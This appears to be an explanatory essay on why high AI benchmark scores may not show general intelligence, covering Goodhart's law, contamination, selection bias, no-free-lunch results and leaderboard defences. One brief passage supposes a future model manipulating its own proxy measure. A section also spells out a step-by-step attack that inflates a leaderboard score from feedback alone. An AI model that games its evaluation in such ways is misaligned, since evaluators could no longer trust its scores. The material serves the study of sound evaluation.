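# Overfitting to AI Benchmarks: Why High Scores on Chosen Tests May Not Show General Intelligence

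## What a benchmark score is, and how people get from a score to a claim of general intelligence

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The problems may be photographs to label, programs to repair or exam questions to answer. Developers train and choose their systems with these scores in mind, and a system can come to do well on the chosen problems while failing others that those problems were meant to represent. The narrowest form of this failure is overfitting, in which a system does better on the problems used to train or select it than on new problems of the same kind. Researchers also disagree about what a high score shows about intelligence in general. Some think scores on different tests rise together because they reflect a broad ability, while others think a score shows little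 beyond performance on the test that produced it.

### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the system must predict; a dataset, split into a training set and an evaluation set (or test set); a metric, which turns answers into a number; and a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by that number. The paper's example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system must name the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the scores no longer separate the leading systems, a state researchers call saturation.

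The split between the two sets does most of the work. Developers may do as they like with the training set, but the score comes from problems that they held out of training. Write *f* for the system, *x*ᵢ for a problem, *y*ᵢ for its correct answer, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The share of wrong answers on *n* held-out problems is the empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

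Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over the whole population of problems from which the evaluation set came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average error on the evaluation set is a sound estimate of the expected error. The evaluation problems must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

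DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, made this format standard in the late 1980s, when it needed a way to tell whether the AI research it funded was making progress. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statistical theory called for strictly limiting access to test sets, but practitioners later put them on the internet. The essay accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks but still argues that competition over benchmark scores has been the main way machine learning advances.

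Large language models, systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions on almost any subject, have loosened the format further. Their training data includes huge crawls of the web, so an evaluator usually cannot know which test problems were in it. Their scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. A model with a calculator and five attempts at each problem may well outscore the same model with one attempt and no calculator.

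### Four claims that people rest on one score

Suppose that a language model answers 180 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, a score of 90%. People may take that score to show any of four things:

1. The model succeeded on 90% of these problems.
2. It would succeed on about 90% of new problems of the same kind, say fresh ones that the same teachers write for the same syllabus.
3. It does well on other kinds of task, such as physics exercises or finding the mistake in a pupil's working.
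4. It does well on tasks in general.

Claim 1 describes only the results on the 200 problems, under one harness and one scoring rule. It can still be wrong, for example if the marking program rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

Claim 2 is an estimate, and the three conditions above are enough to support it. If they hold, the score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), about 2.1 percentage points, so the rate on new problems is probably between 86% and 94%. A longer test would narrow that range, but it would not help if the model had already seen the problems, because the first condition would still fail.

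Claim 3 goes beyond sampling theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yields an inference I. For physics exercises, A has to include something like the assumption that the model solves school problems through reasoning that physics also needs. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, refers to whether a test measures the ability that people say it measures.

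More problems of the same sort cannot settle that question. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why most clearly, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before some time *t* has been green. Those observations fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", where an emerald is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is first examined after *t* and is blue. In the same way, 180 correct answers fit both "can do mathematics" and "can do short, self-contained problems of a sort common on the web". The two descriptions make the same predictions for all 200 problems but different ones for the next unusual problem. Distinguishing them requires problems that vary the suspected feature or that come from the new kind of task itself.

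People usually try to support claim 4 by adding subjects, such as law, programming and spatial puzzles. Reynolds grants that this widens what the test covers, but the rival descriptions still apply to the larger test, since all the subjects may share familiar formats, short tasks and fixed inputs. He regards evidence that scores rise together across subjects as stronger than a count of subjects, though it holds only for the models and tests in the sample. Separate findings do not necessarily combine to support a broader claim. One study might show that the 90% carries over to new problems, and another that a tutoring product built on the model helps pupils. Both could be sound without showing that the benchmark score predicts the product's success, because the second study concerns a different system with different users. Reynolds does allow that evidence can accumulate when each study starts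 from the cases that the previous one reached.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, reports a harsher view from other critics, that presenting a dataset as general purpose is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive". Reynolds's position is more useful for evaluation because it specifies what further evidence would support a broader claim.

Claim 4 also depends on what "general intelligence" means, and people in the debate have used the phrase in several ways. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, distinguishes high performance across diverse tasks from the ability to accumulate and recombine skills, an idea it takes from a 2019 work by the AI researcher François Chollet. The second meaning is closer to learning, and writers who favour it tend to ask either whether a system succeeds on tasks unlike those it trained on or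 how quickly it picks up a new one.

These can come apart. A model whose training covered every school subject might have great breadth and still fail at a newly invented board game, while a fast learner might play the game badly at first and well after ten rounds. The 90% score is modest evidence of breadth. It bears on unfamiliar tasks only if the problems were unfamiliar, and it reveals almost nothing about speed of learning, because a single score carries no record of how much training went into it. (One formal proposal, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.)

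### What happens when the score becomes a target

A benchmark score is a proxy, something measured in place of what one wants to know. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." (Radix UK, *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*). Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. According to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the relationships then broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes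 from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell described a problem closer to that of benchmarks. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. He applied this to school achievement tests, which he wrote may well be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence" (Campbell, 2011, journal reprint). Once scores become the goal of teaching, he argued, the tests lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching too.

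Campbell gives the example of a scheme in Texarkana in which contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. In the terms used above, the client was paying for results that supported claim 3, but the contractors' results supported only claim 1. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell adds that people were still debating whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar items from other tests. AI developers face much the same question when they train on problems that resemble a benchmark's.

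These sayings don't explain how the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms by which pressure on a proxy M can break its relationship to a goal G. The benchmark examples that follow are illustrations based on the school mathematics test.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise. If M = G + noise, then choosing the highest M selects partly for ability and partly for luck. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would solve 85% of such problems in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent across versions, the best of the twenty will score close to 90%, and the excess over 85% will be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because it affects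 every inexact measure. It is also the most tractable. Where ability and noise both follow normal distributions, the expected ability of a candidate that scores *m* is μ + [σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²)](*m* − μ), where μ is the average score, σ_G² the variance of ability among the candidates and σ² the variance of the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, therefore recommends a Bayesian correction, which lowers the estimate of the winner's ability to account for the noise.

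In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes systems into a region where the old relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Among ordinary models, a higher mathematics score may go with more mathematical ability. But near the top of the scale, most of the remaining "wrong" answers could be due to errors in the answer key, and a model would have to reproduce those errors to get from 97% to 100%. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to foresee because evidence from the ordinary range doesn't show that the relationship will change.

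The causal mechanism involves an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both go up, but the correlation between them will probably weaken. A developer who trains a model to eliminate implausible options in multiple-choice questions can likewise raise its mathematics score without improving its mathematical ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length yields longer answers of no higher quality.

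Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. A benchmark's maintainers want to learn what models can do, but a company may want to top the leaderboard, which it could do by training on a copy of the test. The second party might also be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets that possibility aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy, but suggests that later systems might be able to.

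A forum post about this classification, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that Goodhart's law does not seem to have originally been about the regressional kind, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. That seems fair as history, since Goodhart was describing what happens when a measure is used for control, and selection by luck can happen without anyone responding to the measure. The wide definition is still useful for benchmarks, because picking the top scorer on a leaderboard can select for luck even if no one games it.

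El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, optimising the measure can start to harm the goal.

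### Overfitting, contamination and distribution shift

Suppose the model that scored 90% on the original test scores 80% on a second one. The drop could have several causes, which discussions of benchmarks often confuse with one another.

If the second test contains new problems of the same kind and difficulty, and the drop is too large to be due to chance, the model has overfitted. The 90% was an overestimate, and claim 2 fails. The term "overfitting" describes the gap, whatever its cause.

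One possible cause is contamination, the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because a web crawl collects published tests along with everything else. Contamination can distort comparisons between models more than it distorts any single score. In the words of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". Cramming in the essay's sense includes training on similar material as well as on the test items. The two should be treated separately, because a model that practised on thousands of similar school problems may be able to solve new ones. In that case, claim 2 still stands and the doubt applies to claim 3 instead.

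Adaptive overfitting can occur even when the training data contains no test problems. A developer tests a version of the model, looks at the score, changes something, tests again, and keeps the changes that help. After enough rounds, the test problems have shaped the model through the developer's choices. The independence condition fails, as it does under contamination, but a search of the training data would not reveal the problem. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants see a public ranking on one set of problems throughout the contest, and the final ranking comes from a separate set that the organisers use only once, so comparing scores on the two sets can reveal adaptive overfitting.

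Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the problems a system was trained or tested on and those it is given later. If the second test consists of physics exercises, or of school problems with longer wording and harder arithmetic, a system's score could fall to 80% even if its 90% on the first test was not inflated. A drop caused by distribution shift weakens claim 3 but not claim 2. This matters to anyone who writes a new test to check an old one, because slightly harder problems produce a drop that looks the same as one caused by overfitting.

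## Why passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee passing others

A program could consist only of a table listing the 200 problems on the school mathematics test and their correct answers. It would print the stored answer if a problem exactly matched an entry, and otherwise print nothing. It would score 100%, ten points more than the model in the earlier example, but it could not add 2 and 3 unless that sum was one of the 200 problems.

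As in the grue puzzle, the 200 answers alone are not enough to tell this table from a system that does mathematics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more generally that a finite sample leaves a learning problem underspecified, because far more predictors fit the sample than are optimal for the population it came from.

The table succeeds only because its author had the test first. If an examiner writes the test after receiving the program, and asks for sums of two ten-digit numbers, a table with a billion entries would almost certainly fail, because it would hold only about one in a hundred billion of the nearly 10²⁰ possible pairs. The lookup-table argument is therefore a reason not to infer from a score alone that a program will pass other tests, but it is much weaker when the examiner really did hold the problems back.

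Even a perfect score on randomly chosen problems does not rule out failures on others. A system that fails 1.5% of all problems of some kind will still solve 200 randomly chosen ones without a mistake about one time in twenty. Nor can we tell from the score which problems the system fails. If they are all word problems that contain an irrelevant number, the system may fail every time for someone who needs help with those problems.

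### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute began publishing in the 1990s, show that without an assumption about the world, no learning method can guarantee that a system that passes a finite set of tests will pass others.

Suppose there are only ten possible yes/no questions and a developer has seen the answers to six. The other four questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. Any rule for predicting those answers gets all four right in one of the 16 cases, three right in four cases, two in six cases, one in four cases and none in one case, so it averages two out of four. Every rule has this average, whether it fitted the first six answers perfectly or got them all wrong. If the 16 cases are equally likely, the six known answers do not help predict the other four.

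Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the general result as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where d is the training data, A and B are any two learning algorithms, and Φ is the expected loss on problems outside d. The average runs over every possible assignment of correct answers to questions, with equal weight on each. Leaving out the problems in d matters, because any algorithm can do well on those by memorising them.

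The theorem limits what testing on held-out data can guarantee. In cross-validation, a researcher sets part of the data aside, trains several candidate algorithms on the rest, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the part set aside. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the most errors. Over all possible assignments of answers, the two methods do equally well on average. Wolpert adds that it is hard to construct cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that trust in held-out data rests on an assumption about which problems the world contains. Nobody disputes this assumption, which justifies contests with hidden test sets, but nobody has managed to express it mathematically.

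Learning can still succeed. Almost all of the equally weighted assignments are patternless, and Wolpert does not claim that real problems are drawn evenly from them. He uses the equal weighting to compare algorithms. In his analysis, performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem, so an algorithm does well when it suits the problems that occur.

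Search algorithms look for the best point of a function. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all search algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if every function in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which outputs go with which inputs always gives another function in the set. Functions that give the height of the ground at each point on a map would not form such a set, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling them would produce random spikes unlike real terrain. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problem classes people work on are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

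Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real-world learning problems share a great deal of structure, that neural networks have built-in biases suited to it, and that the no-free-lunch theorem may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice. Wolpert's reply to earlier arguments from simplicity is that they assume a particular distribution over problems, so it is unsurprising that some algorithms suit it better. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much it matters that the distribution is assumed. The same dispute arises when people try to define intelligence by averaging over tasks, for which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard has derived another no-free-lunch result.

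High scores on held-out problems are some evidence that the world has structure. If every assignment of answers were equally likely, a system fixed in advance would have about a 1 in 10³³ chance of getting at least 180 of 200 new yes/no questions right. Anyone who gave a structured world even a modest chance beforehand should think it far more likely after seeing such a score. Wolpert could fairly reply that this modest chance is the assumption he means. Under the theorem, a test score, like most scientific evidence, supports a prediction about new cases only when combined with some belief about how they resemble the old ones.

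### How choosing the best of many inflates a score

Even in a well-structured world with no leaked problems, picking the top scorer selects partly for luck, which is the regressional mechanism described earlier. The amount of luck depends on the number of candidates, the length of the test and how much the candidates' errors overlap.

Suppose a developer trains 200 variants of a model and tests them all on the same 500 problems. Each variant would answer 70% of such problems correctly in the long run, so a single score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' errors are independent, the best variant should therefore score about 70 + 2.75 × 2.05, or 75.6%. On 500 new problems, it should score about 70%. The first score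 would overstate its accuracy by more than five points, even though nobody trained on the test.

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. The expected top score is 73.8% when choosing from 20 variants and 77.0% when choosing from 2,000. Lengthening the test reduces the excess more reliably. With 5,000 problems, the best of 200 variants should score only about 71.8%. A company that tests many private versions and publishes only the best score produces the same kind of excess on a public leaderboard.

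In this example, the variants are equally good, so the winner leads only by luck. If their true accuracies instead varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the noise, the top score would rise to about 78%, and the variant that earned it would have an expected true accuracy of about 74%. The developer would overestimate the winner by about four points, but selecting it would still yield a model about four points better than average.

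It is also unrealistic to assume independent errors, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Failures that all of them share cannot help one variant overtake another. If the scores' random errors have a correlation of ρ between any two variants, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of the 200 equally good variants should score about 72.5% instead of 75.6%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw such shared errors in data from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. When they repeatedly split the private test set at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose or fell together, which they attribute to related classifiers failing on roughly the same items. Shared errors make a ranking more trustworthy than the calculation for independent errors would suggest, but they don't make the scores themselves more accurate,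 because an easy draw of problems still raises every score.

### How repeated feedback leaks the test

In the selection example, the developer built all 200 variants before seeing any scores. Adaptive overfitting can inflate a score much further, because earlier scores also guide what the developer submits next. Blum and Hardt designed an attack that shows how much information such feedback can carry. It works on a leaderboard that keeps its answers secret and returns only a score for each submission. A version for 10,000 yes/no problems runs as follows:

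1. Make 1,000 lists of 10,000 random answers.
2. Submit every list and note its score. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point.
3. Keep the lists that scored above 50%. In the others, flip every answer, so that a list with 49.6% correct becomes one with 50.4% correct.
4. For each problem, take the majority answer across the 1,000 lists, and submit the result.

The final list should score about 60%, although its author never looked at the problems. A random list's score differs from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points on average, so after the flipping, the lists average 50.4%. On any one problem, about 504 of the 1,000 votes should therefore be correct, with a standard deviation of about 16 votes. The majority is correct when more than 500 votes are correct, which happens about 60% of the time because the expected number is a quarter of a standard deviation above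 500. For *k* submissions and *n* problems, with *k* much smaller than *n*, the expected score is roughly ½ + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the weaker lists instead of flipping them, which lowers the result to about 57%, but it still grows with √(*k*/*n*). They simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved steadily as they submitted more lists, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

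If people fix all their systems before any scoring takes place, the scores are much safer. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality combined with a union bound, limits the probability that any of *k* fixed systems has a score more than ε away from its true accuracy to 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). The largest error then grows only with the square root of log *k*. For a test of 10,000 yes/no problems, the two cases compare as follows, in percentage points:

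| Submissions | Largest error if all systems are fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Expected inflation from the attack with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 29 |

An ordinary developer who keeps whatever raises the score is doing a weaker version of the sorting in this attack, so the usual confidence interval for a fixed system no longer applies. Even so, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the photo competition.

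Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits the feedback participants get from a leaderboard. It compares each new score with the participant's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

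This removes most of the information the attacker needs from the random lists. Suppose the margin is one point and the first list scores about 50%. A later list must then exceed 51%, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one in 44 will. After that, the next must exceed 52%, which only about one random list in 30,000 will do. Out of 1,000 submissions, the attacker probably learns that one list is slightly better than the rest. Nearly all the others receive the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which of those to keep and which to flip.

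The proof generalises this idea. With a margin of η, a participant can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions they make. A short record of when the improvements occurred and what the leaderboard then displayed is enough to reconstruct the entire exchange. Relatively few systems could therefore be submitted across all possible exchanges, so Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed systems to all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions, *k*, only through a logarithm.

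They also suggest that this may explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little damage. Researchers who use a score only to check whether their latest system clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if no one requires it.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that this protection would need about a million test problems to guarantee an error of 0.01, and raises the question of whether an organiser with that many should release them for training instead. A participant can also get around the rule by opening a new account for each submission, because every account starts without a previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works even with one account, if submissions are unlimited. The attacker notes which input feature caused the last jump in the published score,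 keeps it, and searches for another that produces a further jump. In a trial with scrambled answers, all ten features the attack selected matched the answers only by chance.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding random noise to both the comparison and the published score. The error bound shrinks as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3), and an attack that seriously biases the original Ladder has little effect on the noisy one. For systems fixed in advance, the bound shrinks as 1/√*n*, so the best guarantee Hardt proved for adaptive use is still weaker.

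These results apply only to claim 2. They assume that the test problems are independent draws from one distribution, and the "true" accuracy in every bound is accuracy on that distribution. Even if a leaderboard had a perfect Ladder, a million school mathematics problems and no leaks, its scores would not bound the systems' accuracy in physics (claim 3), let alone on tasks in general (claim 4).

### When pressure on a proxy makes things worse

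In all the examples above, the chosen system was at least as good as an average candidate, and only its score was misleading. But selecting harder on a score might also leave people with a worse system than selecting gently would. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, this depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose a candidate's measured score is *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is how good the candidate really is, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a gap independent of *G*. Only candidates with *M* above a threshold *m* pass. A perfect candidate passes if ξ exceeds *m* − 1, and a useless one passes if ξ exceeds *m*. The perfect candidate's advantage is the ratio of these two probabilities, and how that ratio changes as *m* rises depends on the shape of the distribution of ξ.

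With normally distributed gaps, the ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises, so stricter selection keeps favouring good candidates. With exponentially distributed gaps, *m* cancels out and the ratio is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal then reaches a plateau, after which raising the measure further has no effect on it. With a power law, under which huge gaps are rare but not negligible, the advantage of good candidates disappears as the threshold rises. If the probability of a gap above *x* falls as *x*^−2.5, a perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely as a useless one to pass a threshold of 2, 1.3 times as likely to pass 10, and 1.03 times as likely to pass 100. Under a power law, therefore, moderate selection improves the expected goal, but extreme selection returns it to its level without selection.

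This is harmful compared with stopping earlier, but not compared with choosing at random. The harm can be unlimited only if the gap between measure and goal depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the gap has a thicker tail for worse candidates, and the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity as the threshold rises. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions will change users' tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while another scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as only suggestive.

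Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, do not assume that the goal and the gap are independent. When both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the gap, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the top scorers, yet the expected goal keeps rising. They call this pattern "benign". It matches the selection example with unequal variants, where the winner's score was too high but the winner was still a good choice. They reserve "strong" for cases in which the expected goal falls to its minimum. In their example, large gaps go together with small values of the goal, and the goal collapses faster when the gap's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which candidates have large gaps as well as how common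 large gaps are.

Maier and colleagues use these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that a trained model never fully satisfies the objective its developers specified, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and training stops short of the optimum. The objective also omits part of what people want. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the gap or know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. Because the gap can grow along any dimension the objective leaves out, they consider the harmful regime a plausible default.

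The argument that the turning point is unknowable in advance seems stronger than the claim about the default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown that real AI systems belong to the dangerous ones. Benchmark scores usually range from 0 to 100%, so if the goal is accuracy on new problems, the gap cannot exceed 100 points and the power-law results do not apply literally.

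Even when scores have a maximum, selecting more strictly for high scores can produce a less capable system if the errors in the scores depend on capability. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is a lookup table of the test's answers, which scores 100%, and that none of the others scores above 95%. A random pick from the top tenth will probably be a capable system, but the candidate with the highest score will be a lookup table.

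### The sceptical conclusion, and what it would need

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude from these gaps that machines will never have general intelligence. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends that view on mathematical grounds and rejects benchmark scores as evidence against it.

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing will almost certainly be ruined, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the environments people live in are non-ergodic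 in a far more complex way. If so, the situations a system encounters after training will never follow the distribution it learned from, and a low error rate on past data cannot guarantee future performance. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so on this view it cannot show how a system will perform once the distribution changes.

Passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee passing others, and the leaderboard bounds have the same limit. Showing that success is impossible would take much more, because the absence of a guarantee that a system will succeed is not evidence that it will fail. A doctor trained on past patients also has no mathematical guarantee about the next one. In the example with ten questions, a rule chosen without information about the last four still got half of them right on average, and it could do far better in a structured world.

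Landgrebe and Smith answer the comparison with people by saying that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But if brains can do this, learning in a non-ergodic world does not by itself make success impossible. Their argument therefore depends on a separate claim, that nobody can ever obtain a mathematical model good enough to give a machine the same ability. They defend that claim at length in a book, and benchmark results neither support nor refute it. Their gambling example also shows that a non-ergodic process can follow a simple rule, since anyone who works out the two multipliers from a few hundred rounds can predict the player's ruin. Landgrebe and Smith respond that real complex systems are not like this. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world and does not follow from non-ergodicity.

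They are more careful about the evidence from tests than their title suggests. They review audits that found leaked problems and faulty marking in well-known benchmarks, and conclude that these flaws weaken the empirical case for general intelligence in machines but do not amount to a case that it is impossible. They also grant that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to resist contamination. They make a testable prediction that, if evaluators keep renewing their test data and withhold it from training, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material.

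## Weighting by simplicity as a remedy, and the objections to it

A program for long addition fits in a few lines, while a table of the sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers needs 81 million entries. If both pass a test of four-digit sums, the difference in length seems a reason to expect the program to do better on five-digit sums. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that such an expectation must rest on some assumption about the world, and a preference for simplicity is a common candidate.

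Researchers have applied the preference for simplicity in two ways. Some favour simple systems, and prove limits on how far such a system's test score can differ from its accuracy on new problems. Others define general intelligence as an average over all tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Both groups appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. But the limits on test scores concern only claim 2, success on new problems of the same kind, while the average over tasks is an attempt to make claim 4 precise.

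### Trusting simple systems

The limit for simple systems depends on a language for describing them, which researchers must fix before anyone draws the test problems. Let L be the length in bits of a system's description in that language. With probability at least 1 − δ, every system in the language satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R(f) is the expected error and R̂(f) the error on the *n* test problems. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, calls a result of this kind the Occam's Razor bound.

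The proof extends the earlier guarantee for systems fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one system's true error exceeds its test error by more than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). The proof divides the permitted risk δ among all the systems in the language, giving a system with an L-bit description the share δ × 2^(−L). If no description is the beginning of another, these shares sum to at most δ. Setting exp(−2*n*ε²) equal to a system's share and solving for ε gives the square root.

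With L = 1,000, *n* = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.083. A system that fails 10% of the test would, with 95% confidence, fail at most about 18.3% of new problems. The bound holds for all systems at once, so it applies however the developer arrived at this one, even by checking the score ten thousand times or training on the test problems. The Ladder protects a test only if an organiser controls the feedback from the start, whereas anyone can apply the Occam bound afterwards by measuring the finished system.

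The bound gives no useful guarantee for a table of answers. Storing the answers to 200 unrelated yes/no questions takes about 200 bits, and for *n* = 200 the bound allows a true error of up to 59%, worse than guessing. For a 20-bit rule with the same perfect score, the limit is about 21%. In the other direction, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) proves that a training method that overfits must "remember" a significant portion of its training data, so the models it produces cannot all have short descriptions.

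Modern systems are too large for this limit to be useful. Even at one bit per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters has L = 10¹², and 50,000 test problems give a limit of about 2,600 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Lowering the limit to ten percentage points would take about 35 trillion problems. The size of the limit doesn't show whether the model has overfitted. If its developers finished it before anyone wrote the test, the ordinary confidence interval applies, whatever the model's size.

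Favouring short systems can also mean giving up accuracy. Suppose a 100-bit system fails 20% of 50,000 problems and a 10,000-bit system fails 12%. The Occam bound limits their true errors to 22.7% and 38.3%, so someone choosing by the bound would take the short one. But if both systems were complete before the test, the longer one's true error is probably below 12.5%, and choosing the short one would be a mistake.

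The proof also doesn't require systems with short descriptions to be simple in any ordinary sense. A researcher could give a huge neural network a ten-bit name, as long as he did so before anyone drew the test problems. L therefore limits how much information about the test could have gone into the choice of system. A test of 200 yes/no problems has 200 bits of answers to memorise, and a ten-bit name can't hold many of them.

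### Describing a large model in a few hundred bits

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, use this freedom to get a useful bound for large image models. They describe how to train a model instead of listing its parameters. Training usually starts from random numbers, so another team following the same instructions gets very different parameters but similar accuracy. The description therefore doesn't need to include the parameters.

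The length of the instructions depends on what their reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything humanity knew about mathematics and machine learning when the test set was created, and who then fell asleep like Rip van Winkle. The description length of a model is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce the result after waking up. The description can just say "Train with momentum 0.9", because people had studied momentum before the test existed, but it has to explain Batch Normalization in full, since researchers invented that technique later and may have adopted it because it raised scores on tests like this one.

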